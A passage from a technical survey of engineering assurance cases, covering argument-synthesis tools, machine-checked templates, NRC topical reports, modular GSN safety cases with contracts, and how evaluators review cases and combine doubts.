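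But these theories are much less substantial than the theory of MC/DC. One splits requirements into functional and non-functional ones. Another treats requirements as correctly captured if they are traceable, consistent and complete. In the synthesis tool, such a theory is a rule that connects a claim to its subclaims, with a short label such as "split into funct and non-funct requirements". The label describes the rule but doesn't explain why anyone should accept it. Ten such rules can generate much of an argument, but that doesn't mean ten bodies of reviewed knowledge support it.

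The HARDENS study was also limited by its evidence. The project often supplied instructions for producing a document instead of the document itself, and Bloomfield assumed that people could follow them. He was illustrating the method and did not judge whether a regulator should accept the system.

Varadarajan and colleagues demonstrated a different use of synthesis, updating the case when the software changes. In their emulated scenario, a programmer adds log4j, a library with a known security vulnerability. Another tool detects the changed code and reruns the analyses that depend on it, which show that the code no longer has a required property. The synthesis assistant then generates a defeater and attaches it to the claim that the property supported. This could prevent a finished case from going out of date unnoticed, provided one of the analyses checks for the problem.

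None of these demonstrations measured how much time the tools saved or how many mistakes they prevented. SoS-VO's *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, the abstract of Bloomfield's talk, describes more effective and efficient safety evaluation as the aim of the work, not as a result. The same measurements are missing for AdvoCATE, an older NASA toolset that automatically fills in GSN templates. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai report using it on real projects with unmanned aircraft, but they present the reductions in time and errors as a hypothesis.

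Bloomfield did measure whether a language model can translate claims into the formal language that synthesis requires. He gave Gemini Pro 285 claims from real safety cases and had it reduce each to a subject, a verb and an object. The model then turned the result back into English, so that he could compare it with the original:

- 101 claims (35%) matched directly.
- 148 (52%) kept their meaning with minor differences.
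- 36 (13%) changed or lost their meaning.

In one case, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". If errors were independent, all the claims in a ten-claim subcase would keep their meaning only about a quarter of the time. Bloomfield's 2024 slides had given an accuracy of about 96%, but they don't show whether he counted errors the same way.

The test can also miss errors. If the model wrongly translates "the assessment was performed" as "the assessment is adequate" and then translates that faithfully back into English, a careful reader will see the change. But if the original is only a phrase, such as "threat assessment by system architecture", the reader may not notice that the model supplied the wrong verb. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to compare the formal claims with the originals.

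The current Bloomfield and Rushby project page offers CLARISSA's tools through Adelard, so people outside the project can try them. In 2025 Bloomfield still described the synthesis assistant as a research tool and listed "theories hard to understand" among the difficulties. He thinks people should concentrate on understanding the theories and whether they apply, and he calls the rest "knitting". Difficulty understanding the theories is therefore a more serious problem than any fault in the software.

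### Templates with machine-checked proofs

A reviewer can miss a gap in a template's reasoning, so several groups have written assurance arguments in formal logic and checked them with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. In *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2014) wants the reasoning to approach the standard of mathematical proof.

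In 2013, Yoshiki Kinoshita and Makoto Takeyama proposed treating an assurance case as a proof in a theory. They use "theory" in the logician's sense of a vocabulary and statements accepted without proof. The argument becomes a proof from those statements, and a proof assistant such as Agda can check it. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion must then dispute a definition or an accepted statement. This is useful, but such a theory may consist entirely of assumptions about a single system. A flawless proof from those assumptions would not make the theory credible in the way Bloomfield and Rushby require.

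Isabelle/SACM connects the proof assistant Isabelle with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard format for assurance cases, so that a case can combine proofs with ordinary evidence. Simon Foster and colleagues tested it on Tokeneer, a demonstration system that controls entry to a secure room. They wrote the system's specification in Isabelle, proved security requirements about it, and linked the proofs to the informal parts of the case. If a change to the specification makes a proof fail, Isabelle reports the failure. Foster and colleagues don't expect to formalise a whole assurance case, because deciding whether a formal model describes the real system requires informal methods.

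The work closest to pre-certified templates is by Torin Viger, Logan Murphy, Marsha Chechik and colleagues, who used the proof assistant Lean. They formalised several common ways of splitting a claim and proved under which conditions the subclaims guarantee the parent. Take the claim that a flight controller is safe in every situation in a set D, which the authors split into sets D₁ to Dₙ. Let P(d) mean that the controller is safe in situation d. A template for this split needs two conditions:

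- every d in D belongs to at least one of D₁ to Dₙ
- P(d) holds for every d in each of those sets.

By the first condition, every situation in D belongs to some Dᵢ, and by the second, the controller is safe in that situation. The controller is therefore safe throughout D. Once Lean has checked this proof, nobody has to check the general rule again when applying it to a car or an insulin pump.

Whoever writes a case still has to support the two conditions. If they split flight into "in the air", "on the ground" and "in transition", they have to decide whether a bounced landing belongs to one of these. Lean can confirm that the three sets cover a list of situations someone has typed in, but it can't identify a situation missing from the list.

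The National Academies point out that third parties can easily audit formal proofs automatically, so nobody has to trust the reasoning. They add that a formal model is useful only if it is faithful to what it represents. The proofs about WPA2, for example, were correct but left out the reinstallation of keys. A proved template can rule out gaps between its claims, but people still have to judge the definitions, the assumptions and the evidence. They also have to trust the proof assistant, though this is a smaller risk because many other users depend on the same program.

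A template for splitting claims is easy to prove because it relies on almost no facts about the world. The theory of MC/DC relies on facts about how programmers make mistakes and how testers choose inputs, which nobody can prove by logic. Machine checking therefore works best for the parts of a theory that specialists are least likely to dispute.

### Topical reports as pre-certified theories

The NRC has long used a form of pre-certification. A company or industry group can send the agency a topical report, which covers one safety subject that matters to several nuclear plants, such as a method for predicting fuel temperatures. NRC staff review the report and write a safety evaluation that lists limitations and conditions. The company then publishes an approved version that includes the evaluation.

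To use the method, a plant owner cites the approved version in an application. The staff don't review the method again, but they check that it suits the plant and that the owner has met the limitations and conditions. Every later user can therefore rely on the safety evaluation to support the credibility claim, but has to support the applicability claims separately.

One such report covers the Highly Integrated Protection System, or HIPS, a set of electronic modules for building systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Mirion (2026), a company that promotes HIPS, says development began in 2010 with the reactor designer NuScale. The NRC received the topical report in 2015 and approved the platform for safety-related use in 2017.

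The approval came with more than 60 action items for anyone who cites the report. One requires users to show that their platform is unchanged from the one the NRC evaluated, or to identify every change and show that the changed platform still meets the regulations. Others require them to explain how their complete system meets particular parts of the nuclear safety standards. NuScale cited the report in its application for a small reactor and included a table showing where the application dealt with each item. NRC staff reviewed these answers in their evaluation of the reactor, which they finished in 2020.

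This is much more work than citing a theory with a few simple conditions. But most of the items concern the particular reactor, and somebody would have had to check them even without a topical report. Because of the approval, NRC staff didn't have to review the basic design of the modules from scratch.

HIPS is weaker evidence that pre-certification saves work across an industry. NuScale had submitted the report itself, so its application does not show one company benefiting from another's approval. Mirion now presents the platform as an option for operating plants. Its use there would be a better test, though plant owners may need to amend their licences even with an approved platform. According to Mirion, the NRC aims to review an amendment within 12 months.

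Theories approved through topical reports can also turn out to be incomplete. Nuclear fuel conducts heat less well as it is used, so old fuel gets hotter than new fuel at the same power. Many computer methods that the NRC approved before 1999 did not include this effect. In 2009 the NRC warned the industry that these methods could underestimate fuel temperatures, and in 2012 it required the owners of several plants to estimate how much the omission affected their safety calculations.

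Several plants had the same problem because they relied on the same kind of method, but the NRC knew which plants used it and could require them to respond. US rules also require plant owners to report errors in the methods they use to analyse emergency cooling. If an error changes the predicted peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding by more than 50 °F (28 °C), they have to report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for further action.

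A theory that is only "generally accepted" has none of these arrangements. If researchers found a mistake in it, they could publish a correction, but nobody would have a list of the cases that cite it or the power to reopen them. Each theory in a library of pre-certified theories therefore needs a fixed version, a written evaluation, a list of its users and somebody responsible for telling them about errors. This costs money, and the HIPS report took about two years to approve, so it makes sense only for theories that many people will use.

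### Theories from standards bodies

Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish these theories instead of guidelines. Standards committees already bring together many of the right specialists, and their documents are versioned and widely used.

This appears feasible. The organisation behind DO-178C also publishes DO-248C, a companion document that includes a rationale for the guidelines. Holloway has reconstructed the assurance case implied by DO-178C, so at least some of the reasoning can be recovered after a committee has finished. The committee could record it more easily and reliably at the time.

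NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, proposed a method called NEI 20-07 for preventing one software fault from disabling several safety systems at once. The method starts with first principles for protecting against such faults and derives hardware and software design objectives from them. It also proposes using an assurance case to show that the software and its platform address the problem. A developer who can't meet one objective may be able to satisfy the principle behind it in another way. But NEI represents the companies that would use the method, so a regulator would still need to evaluate the principles independently.

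Committees may find it harder to agree on theories than on guidelines. Two members can support the same testing requirement for different reasons, and they can publish it in a guideline without settling whose reasoning is right. To publish a theory, they would have to agree on the reasoning or record their disagreement as a defeater. This would slow them down, but users would benefit from knowing that the experts disagreed.

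Keeping theories up to date would be a bigger problem. Nineteen years passed between DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. In 2008, researchers reported how strongly program structure affects MC/DC, and a theory revised on the same schedule would have waited years for a correction. Standards bodies would need a way to publish warnings and new conditions between full revisions, as the NRC does with its notices.

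Replacing guidelines altogether would also make ordinary work harder, because a team building its tenth conventional flight computer mainly needs a list of objectives to meet. Standards bodies could keep the list and attach a theory to each important objective, starting with those that involve widely used methods such as MC/DC, whose weaknesses researchers have already measured.

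## Dividing a case into modules

Even when an assurance case cites every theory instead of including it, the part about the particular system can be too large for one team to write and keep up to date. An aircraft may run a dozen programs from several suppliers, and each supplier knows its own programs best. Authors can therefore divide the case into modules, which are separately managed parts with stated interfaces to each other.

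A module argues about a part or aspect of one system, such as an aircraft, while a theory doesn't depend on any particular system. Changing the aircraft can therefore make a module's conclusion false, but it can only make a theory inapplicable.

When several programs share a computer, engineers often use a memory management unit, which is hardware that stops one program from writing to another's memory. Suppose one module of an aircraft's assurance case claims that no program on the aircraft can corrupt another's memory. The module cites a theory that explains why such hardware works and under which conditions, for example that only the operating system can change its settings. It then shows that this aircraft meets those conditions.

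If the theory comes with a template, the authors can fill it in for the aircraft and manage the resulting subcase as a separate module. The subcase's top claim is the one that the rest of the case can use. A second aircraft would need its own module, but that module could cite the same theory.

### What a module has to disclose

Modular safety cases grew out of integrated modular avionics, in which aircraft programs share computers instead of each having its own. This lets an operator add a program, move one to another computer or buy hardware from a different vendor. As Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, pointed out, arguing for every possible configuration would be far too expensive for all but small systems. Arguing for only one would mean writing a new safety case after every change. He proposed dividing the case along the same lines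 as the system, and listing seven things in the interface of each module:

1. the claims that the module supports
2. the evidence it presents
3. the context it defines, such as operating conditions
4. claims that still need support from some other module
5. claims in other named modules that the argument relies on
6. evidence in other named modules that it relies on
7. context in other named modules that it relies on.

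Kelly describes this interface as a "grey box". Readers don't see the whole argument, but they see all the evidence and context, because these may conflict with another module. As a warning, he cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. Engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, on which one value always fit in a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, the value became too large, and the navigation system shut down.

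The current GSN standard requires less. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a module's default interface shows all the context relevant to the claims it offers or needs, but only the evidence that its authors have made public. Authors can also publish a narrower interface for a particular partner. This helps suppliers protect trade secrets, but it can hide a conflict. For example, two modules may rest on different analyses of how the same component fails. Kelly considers it hard to check that such analyses agree, and doing so requires seeing both.

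### Public goals, away goals and contracts

GSN has symbols for the connections between modules. Authors mark a goal (GSN's word for a claim) as public if other modules may refer to it. In another module, the same claim appears as an away goal, a rectangle that also names the module containing its support. Authors must not add support beneath an away goal, because that support belongs in the named module. They can use away goals to support a claim, to provide context or to replace a justification that needs an argument of its own. Away context and away solutions refer to context and evidence in other modules in the same way.

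An away goal ties the argument to one particular module. Authors who want to be able to change the supporting module later can instead mark a goal as "to be supported by contract". A contract is a separate record of which claim in one module supports which claim in another, and under which assumptions. If a new supplier takes over, the authors can update the contract without changing the module that needs the support.

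Denney and Pai, who work on the AdvoCATE toolset, considered GSN's rules for modules ambiguous and wrote formal ones. Their rules cover which nodes may connect and which modules an author may refer to. A public goal doesn't have to be at the top of its module. Authors can't refer to a module nested inside a neighboring module, or to one nested two levels down inside their own. Denney and Pai considered relaxing these limits, but thought this would lose some of the benefit of hiding a module's contents. A program can use such rules to find references to hidden goals.

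Teams that use different tools can exchange modular cases through the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). The table lists the main equivalents between GSN and SACM from *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which also publishes the GSN standard.

| In GSN | In SACM |
|---|---|
| Module | ArgumentPackage |
| Away goal | Claim that cites another Claim |
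| Contract module | ArgumentPackageBinding |
| Goal to be supported by contract | Claim marked "needsSupport", with an extra tag |

SACM connects packages through elements listed in an ArgumentPackageInterface, while GSN connects modules through away elements. SCSC regards the two kinds of contract as equivalent in meaning. A tool that ignored the extra tag would make a supplier's finished module look incomplete, because an unfinished goal also becomes a claim marked "needsSupport".

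### One link in an avionics case

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that includes BAE Systems and General Dynamics UK, tried these ideas on an aircraft system. The UK Ministry of Defence funded the work in 2006. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, shows a simplified link between two modules from this work. The applications module covers the programs, and the architecture module covers the computing platform they share. The platform gives each program a partition, a part of the computer that other programs can't interfere with.

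| | Applications module | Architecture module |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Needed: the architecture prevents undesired communication between applications | Offered: the platform partitions the applications |
| Where it has to hold, or does hold | Every application on the aircraft | Partitions p and q only |
| Other assumptions | Applications may communicate through predefined mechanisms | The operating system may have to be in particular modes |

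The limit to partitions p and q appears low in the architecture argument, so a reader who saw only the top claim would miss it. Fenn and colleagues therefore include such limits in the context of the claim that a module offers.

Somebody has to compare the two columns to check the link. If the aircraft has only two applications, in partitions p and q, the range is sufficient. If it also has a third, in partition r, there are three pairs of applications, and the architecture module covers only one. The contract then fails until the argument covers all three pairs or the designers remove the third application.

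The checker must also establish what partitioning prevents. If the argument covers only memory, an application might still send unwanted messages over a shared data bus. The operating system's modes are harder to handle, because the applications team may not know they exist. Somebody has to show that the system is in one of the modes the argument covers whenever the applications run.

Write U for all the conditions under which the claim is needed, and V for the conditions under which the other module supports it. The contract needs

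U ⊆ V,

meaning that every condition in U is also in V. It isn't enough for the two sets to overlap. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a claim that must hold seven days a week, with support that covers only Monday to Friday. Both contexts are true every Tuesday, but the contract is invalid.

In Assurance 2.0 terms, a contract is an argument step with the side-claim that U ⊆ V. This side-claim resembles the applicability claim for a theory, except that the support comes from another team's argument about the same system.

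### What the case study changed

Kelly proposed recording each contract in a table with the matched claims, the context and evidence that the modules agree on, and the cross-references between them. Fenn and colleagues found these tables hard to use. It was unclear exactly what belonged in them, and they had no place to explain why one claim supports another. They were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the argument couldn't see the links.

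The existing symbols also couldn't show whether an undeveloped goal would be supported by another module or was simply unfinished. Authors could point to the module that would support the goal, but then they had to choose that module in advance.

The group solved this by writing the contract as a small GSN argument. The needed claim is at the top, the offered claims are at the bottom, and a strategy and a justification can go between them. GSN normally forbids adding support beneath an away goal, but the group made an exception for the needed claim in a contract. The 2021 GSN standard includes these contract modules and still allows tables for simpler links.

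The group also changed the test for context. Kelly had asked for the modules' combined context to be consistent. The simplest way to show this is a direct match, which Fenn and colleagues considered unrealistic for modules that different teams write independently. They instead ask whether the offered claim satisfies the needed claim throughout the needed claim's context, and whether the contexts of both modules can be true at once. These are better questions, though the group admits that answering them remains complex.

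Kelly's procedure for joining modules was to match claims, check consistency and confirm that cross-references exist. The 2021 standard adds a check that the support is sufficient. Without this check, authors could match two claims on the same subject even if one is much weaker.

### When guarantees depend on each other

A contract between components of a system usually has two parts, assumptions A and a guarantee G. A component's engineers have to show only that A → G, and somebody else has to show that A is true in the finished system. Software engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and it lets teams work separately. Kelly applied the idea to safety arguments, where a module's assumptions are the claims it needs and its guarantees are the claims it supports.

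The method can go wrong when two guarantees depend on each other. Suppose two programs share some memory. One team shows that program 1 stays within its own area as long as program 2 does, and the other team shows the reverse. If P and Q are the claims that programs 1 and 2 stay within their areas, the teams have established

Q → P and P → Q.

Both statements are true if both programs overwrite everything, so together they don't support P or Q. The teams can solve this by showing that each program depends only on what the other did earlier. Write P(t) for "program 1 has behaved properly up to step t", and Q(t) for the same claim about program 2. The teams then need to show that P(0) and Q(0) are true and that, for every t,

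Q(t) → P(t + 1) and P(t) → Q(t + 1).

Both programs behave properly at the start, so they do so at step 1, therefore also at step 2, and so on.

Modules can depend on each other in a loop without making the argument circular. As Kelly noted, two modules can support different claims in each other. In an example by McGeorge and Glomsrud, the whole system depends on component 3, component 3 on component 2, and component 2 on the system. But component 2 relies only on an assumption about the system's surroundings, not on anything the system guarantees. A reviewer can't tell whether an argument is circular from a diagram that shows only modules and arrows, and has to follow the individual claims.

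### Clashing contexts and interactions that no module owns

Modules can also rest on assumptions that are reasonable separately but not together. In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C. Both assumptions are true at exactly 20°C, but nobody could operate a useful system at only that temperature. Kelly advises authors not to restrict context more than their argument requires. Similarly, a power adaptor approved for 110–250 volts is useful in more countries than one approved for 110–120.

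He gives similar advice about the claims a module needs. Authors should state the least they can accept, and ask for a result instead of a particular way of achieving it. For example, "The platform keeps the applications' memory separate" leaves a supplier free to choose the mechanism. A claim that names one vendor's hardware would have to change if the vendor changed.

Some dangers come from how components interact, even when each component behaves as its own module claims. Clive Pygott, who wrote the avionics case that Kelly divided into modules, describes one that can arise when the system starts. Integrated avionics can detect a failed program and move its work elsewhere. A program that starts quickly might report a slower neighbor as failed because the neighbor hasn't begun to communicate. The system could then use up much of its spare capacity before any real fault occurs. If neither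 program's contract mentions start-up times, both teams can meet their contracts and still produce this result.

Kelly's remedy is to give interactions their own modules. One covers the interactions between particular applications and draws on two supporting modules, one about the mechanisms applications use to communicate and one about unintended interference. He takes the distinction between intended and unintended interactions from an early version of EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics. That standard also recognizes unintended interactions through intended connections. For instance, a failed computer may flood a shared data bus with meaningless messages, so that other computers can't use it. The team responsible for normal communication and the team responsible for interference might each expect the other to deal with this. The case therefore needs a named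 owner for every interaction, though this doesn't help with interactions nobody has thought of.

### Specialists working in their own modules

McGeorge and Glomsrud want engineers to contribute to a modular case without learning the theory behind contracts or advanced GSN. They build on a method by Damir Nešić and colleagues, whose argument templates used the terms and theorems of contract-based design. McGeorge and Glomsrud think few practicing engineers would know those terms and theorems.

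In their version, people who know contract-based design first draw up a structure of all the components, with the assumptions and guarantees of each. Each component then gets a module in which specialists argue that its guarantees hold if its assumptions do. Each connection between components also gets a module, in which somebody argues that what one side provides satisfies what the other assumes. Their example, a system with three components, has four component modules (including one for the whole system) and four connection modules.

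Suppose a ferry has a battery that works safely as long as its cooling water stays below 40°C. Battery engineers can argue for this without knowing how the cooling system works. The cooling engineers show that their system keeps the water below 35°C. The connection module only has to show that water below 35°C is also below 40°C. If a new cooling system guarantees only that the water stays below 38°C, somebody has to check the connection again, but the battery module stays the same. If the guaranteed limit is 42°C, the connection fails even if both component modules are sound.

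Nešić and colleagues had allowed a component's guarantee to support the system's guarantee directly. McGeorge and Glomsrud put an assumption between the two, so that whoever writes the system module doesn't need to know which component will meet the assumption. If engineers replace the component, they revise the connection module and can keep the argument for the system.

McGeorge and Glomsrud treat contract-based design as a theory. The case cites it and uses the structure of assumptions and guarantees as evidence, provided that competent people have checked it. The arguments inside the modules then don't need to include a justification for combining modules this way. But the theory only helps keep the specifications consistent with each other. If nobody wrote into the battery's contract that salt water must not reach the battery, every connection could pass its check and the battery could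 still catch fire. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave it to subject specialists to show that the contracts are complete.

Consistent contracts don't prove that a real component behaves as its contract claims. Sljivo (2018) points out in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* that proving this takes further evidence. He concludes that engineers who reuse a component should also reuse its safety argument and the evidence behind it. He separates contracts that matter in every system from those that matter only in particular ones, so the next user knows what to examine again.

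### Application conditions on the railways

Railway engineers have a formal way of passing assumptions from one safety case to another. EN 50129 distinguishes between safety cases for

- a generic product, such as a device that detects trains
- a generic application, such as a standard design for a level crossing
- a specific application, such as the crossing on a particular road.

A product's safety case includes a list of "safety-related application conditions", which are things its users must do or ensure for the product to be safe. Anyone who builds on that safety case has to show, for each condition, either that they have met it or that they have added it to their own list for the next user.

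Axle counters, for example, count the wheels that enter and leave a section of track, and treat the section as empty when the numbers match. After a fault, somebody may have to reset the count to zero. If a train is still in the section, the signals could then let another train in. The manufacturer can't control who resets the counter, so it could impose the condition that anyone doing so must first confirm that the section is empty. The signalling designers might meet this condition by keeping the signals at danger until a slow train has passed through safely. Otherwise they could pass the condition on to the railway's operator, who would need a rule for staff and evidence that staff follow it.

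This arrangement makes an assumption less likely to be overlooked between two organisations, but it can move work to people who are less able to do it. A designer under pressure may pass on a condition that a small design change would have removed, and operators may be left with a long list of rules that work only if nobody makes a mistake.

A generic product safety case is better seen as a module that many cases share than as a pre-certified theory. Many projects can rely on one approval, as they can with such a theory, but the case is about a particular product, so a change to the product can make its conclusion false.

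### Tracing a change through the modules

When engineers change a component, the module's authors first revise its argument. They then compare the module's new interface with the old one. If a claim, assumption or piece of published evidence has changed, they recheck every contract that mentions it. If a contract fails, the module on the other side has lost support, and its authors must check whether they can still offer their own claims. The process continues until every affected contract holds again.

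Kelly describes how far different changes could spread. If engineers rewrite an application but keep its guarantees, only its module needs revision. If the rewrite also changes how the application interacts with another, the module about interactions needs revision too. A change to how the platform manages memory could affect almost every module, because so many arguments depend on it. The table gives his estimates for an avionics case with 14 modules, assuming the revised modules keep the same interfaces.

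| Change | Modules that need work | Existing modules left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Modify one application | 1 revised | 13 |
| Add an application | 1 new and 2 revised | 12 |
| Introduce a new type of hardware | The hardware module and any others that address hardware | The rest |

Version numbers can defeat the purpose of dividing the case. If every module cites an exact version of the others, a change to one document forces revisions to those that cite it, then to those that cite them. If modules support each other, the revisions might never end. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests considering a separate index of the versions that currently belong together. It also suggests giving a claim a new identifier if its scope changes. A contract that still has the old identifier will then visibly fail, instead of pointing to a claim whose meaning has changed.

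Contracts don't show every dependency, because two modules with no contract between them may cite the same theory. The case therefore also needs a record of which modules cite which theories.

The evidence that modules reduce rework is weak. Kelly's figures are illustrations, not measurements from a project. Fenn and colleagues worked on a substantial industrial case, but they reported how to write contracts, not how much time they saved. McGeorge and Glomsrud draw on industrial experience and expect their method to minimize rework, but they give no figures. Sljivo used real examples to test whether his methods are feasible, but not whether they save effort.

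The expected saving is still plausible, since a team that can show its contracts still hold has a good reason not to reopen the other modules. Regulators also have to accept that reason, and Kelly noted that the savings depend on a certification process that doesn't automatically re-examine the whole case after each change. Writing interfaces and contracts takes time upfront, so the approach is most likely to save time overall for systems that change often and mostly within module boundaries. A project could test this by recording the hours spent on each change, including work on contracts, and comparing them with the hours spent on similar changes to an undivided case.

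## Reviewing a case that rests on external theories

Theories and modules both let reviewers accept material without working through it again. Reviewers then have to decide what to read closely and should record what they left unread. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the evaluators' job only in outline, and in 2024 were still preparing a separate paper on the evaluators' point of view. Besides reading the developers' case, evaluators may commission independent analyses, which can produce new evidence and change the case. Bloomfield and Rushby's existing advice suggests seven tasks, which need different people.

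| Task | Who is competent to do it |
|---|---|
| 1. List the theories and every place the case uses them | An assurance engineer who can follow the whole argument |
| 2. Check the version and provenance of each theory | Anyone careful with documents |
| 3. Examine the credibility and applicability claims | A specialist with no stake in the theory, working with an engineer who knows the system |
| 4. Check the reasoning that joins the theories | The assurance engineer, with a specialist from each side of the join |
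| 5. Inspect selected theories in depth | Outside specialists, preferably from more than one field |
| 6. Record defeaters and remaining doubts | Anyone can raise a doubt, and the lead evaluator decides whether the developers have answered it |
| 7. Write the sentencing statement | The evaluators who make or recommend the decision |

The cheap tasks come first because they can make expensive ones unnecessary. If the publisher has withdrawn the cited version of a theory, nobody needs to pay a specialist to study it.

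### From the list of theories to the joins between them

Suppose evaluators are reviewing the case for a reactor's shutdown system, which cites theories of statistical testing, MC/DC and static analysis. CLARISSA can generate what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "theory view", a summary of the theories in a case and the models the case's authors applied them to. The view can list only theories that the case's authors named. An author who writes "the tests are sufficient because they executed every statement" is relying on a theory of testing without citing one. The assurance engineer therefore has to read the justifications as well as the list.

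For each theory, someone then compares the cited version with the current one and asks the publisher about known errors. They also check that the reviewers named in the credibility claim read the cited version and not an earlier one.

One person can rarely judge both credibility and applicability. A statistician knows what it means for test demands to be independent, but may not know that this shutdown system keeps some data in memory after a restart. The plant's engineers know about the memory but may not see why it matters. The statistician and the engineers should examine the applicability claims together, since they could all miss the problem if they worked separately.

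The connections between theories need their own check because each specialist can approve one theory and assume that somebody else is responsible for the next. In the shutdown system's case, the static analysis might cover the source code, while the statistical tests ran on the installed program. A compiler produced the installed program from the source code, and neither theory is about compilers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a similar example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Developers use test coverage to argue that a program has no unreachable code, and their side-claim is that they measured the coverage on the executable code. If they measured it on the source code, the side-claim is false, even if they ran the tests well.

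### Inspecting theories in depth

Evaluators can't inspect every theory in depth, so they should choose the ones whose failure would do the most damage to the case. These include theories that support many steps, new theories, and theories shared by lines of argument that are supposed to be independent. Choosing one theory at random is also worthwhile, because it keeps authors from predicting which citations will be inspected.

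Specialists inspecting a theory should try to make it fail. They might repeat a proof, rerun an experiment under slightly different conditions, or build a small system that meets the theory's conditions but lacks the predicted property. The experiments on MC/DC and program structure were roughly this kind of test.

The evaluators record what they find as defeaters, which the developers must answer. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the doubts that remain by risk:

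- A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so developers can't leave it as a residual doubt.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many similar ones could exceed it together. Ten unresolved warnings from a static analysis tool might be acceptable when 100 are not.
- A group of minor doubts is manageable if its number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

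A finished case may contain only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones. A specialist can estimate how likely a theory is to be wrong, but whoever is accountable for the system should decide whether to accept the risk.

### What to put in the sentencing statement

The sentencing statement should let somebody who wasn't at the review understand why the evaluators decided as they did. For a case that cites theories, it should therefore say which theories the decision depends on, which ones the evaluators inspected and which they accepted on other people's authority. For the shutdown system, part of it might read:

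> The evaluators accept that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This decision depends mainly on the theory of statistical testing, which they inspected in depth. An independent team repeated 200 of the tests. The evaluators relied on published reviews of MC/DC and did not examine its reasoning. Their main remaining doubt is whether the test demands represent conditions during start-up. They would reconsider the decision if the operator changed the start-up procedure or the publisher of the testing theory withdrew the cited version.

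The last sentence of the example is easy to leave out, but readers can use it later to tell which changes matter. If the evaluators reject a case, the statement should name the claim that failed and the support that could have established it.

### When nobody objects to a justification

In CLARISSA, a justification stands unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) considered having reviewers tick a box for each justification they accept. They preferred defeaters because a defeater, unlike an unticked box, can record why a step is unsound.

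This is a good reason to use defeaters to record objections, but it doesn't help with steps that have no defeaters. Such a step looks the same in the diagram whether a specialist studied it for a week and found nothing wrong or nobody looked at it.

By default, the software treats a theory more strictly when it is inserted as an external subcase than when it is only named in the text of a justification. For a subcase, the software uses any existing assessment and otherwise treats the subcase's claim as unsupported. It ignores the text of justifications when it works out which claims have support, so an unassessed theory named only there does not leave a claim unsupported. The software also checks only that evidence is present, and leaves people to judge its quality.

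Reviewers can reverse the default with the existing tools. CLARISSA treats an uninvestigated defeater as a doubt, which makes the affected claim and the claims above it unsupported. At the start of a review, somebody could attach a doubt to every step that relies on a theory. A named reviewer would then resolve each doubt and record the reason. Doing this for every step in a case with hundreds of nodes would encourage people to clear doubts mechanically, so it makes sense to reserve it for steps that rely on theories.

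### Adding up doubts

After reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, they may want to know how much doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that it is true, and doubt as one minus that probability.

Their earlier method adds the doubts about everything a claim depends on:

doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(S₁) + doubt(S₂) + … + doubt(Sₙ).

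If a claim needs two subclaims with doubts of 3% and 2%, its own doubt is at most 5%. This holds however the two are related, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum. Repeating the calculation up the argument gives the doubt about the top claim. SRI's slides *Confidence Measures* add that assessors can adjust the figure where a step rests on a particularly strong or weak theory. The slides recommend using the numbers to find weak parts of an argument or to compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision.

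The total doubt soon becomes large. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the method on a fragment with only seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. The published arguments that Diemert and Weber counted had an average of 110 items of evidence. With that many items, a doubt of 1% about each would add up to more than 100%, and the calculation would guarantee nothing about the top claim.

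In their December 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use, because it always gives low confidence at the top and takes little account of how the argument works. The new method starts from how the subclaims are related. The table shows several of its formulas for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
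|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how their errors are related | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| They cover equal, separate parts of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| They support the same claim, and one covers everything the others do | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| They support the same claim in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

(For separate parts, each figure is the confidence within that part.)

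The same three numbers can thus give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on which row the assessor chooses. Choosing the right row matters more than deciding whether a subclaim deserves 85% or 87%.

At each step, the new method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In one example, the subclaim has 80% confidence, the side-claim 90% and the inference itself 95%, so the parent claim has 68.4%. If the side-claim is that a theory is correct, and confidence in the theory is 90%, confidence in the parent claim cannot exceed 90%, however much evidence supports the subclaim.

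Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation can understate confidence. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in a claim because of testing, and 90% confident in it because of static analysis. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. If the assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are different enough, the calculation multiplies 99.5% by 90%, which gives about 89.5%, less than testing alone. Doubt about whether a second method adds anything is no reason to trust the first one less, so the assessors could reasonably keep the 95%.

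### Two lines of support that share a theory

Multiplying doubts is especially misleading when two lines of support rest on the same theory. Suppose two teams each run a test campaign, and either campaign would be enough to support a claim. Both teams interpret their results using the same theory, T. Assessors have 2% doubt about T and, separately, 1% doubt about how each team did its work.

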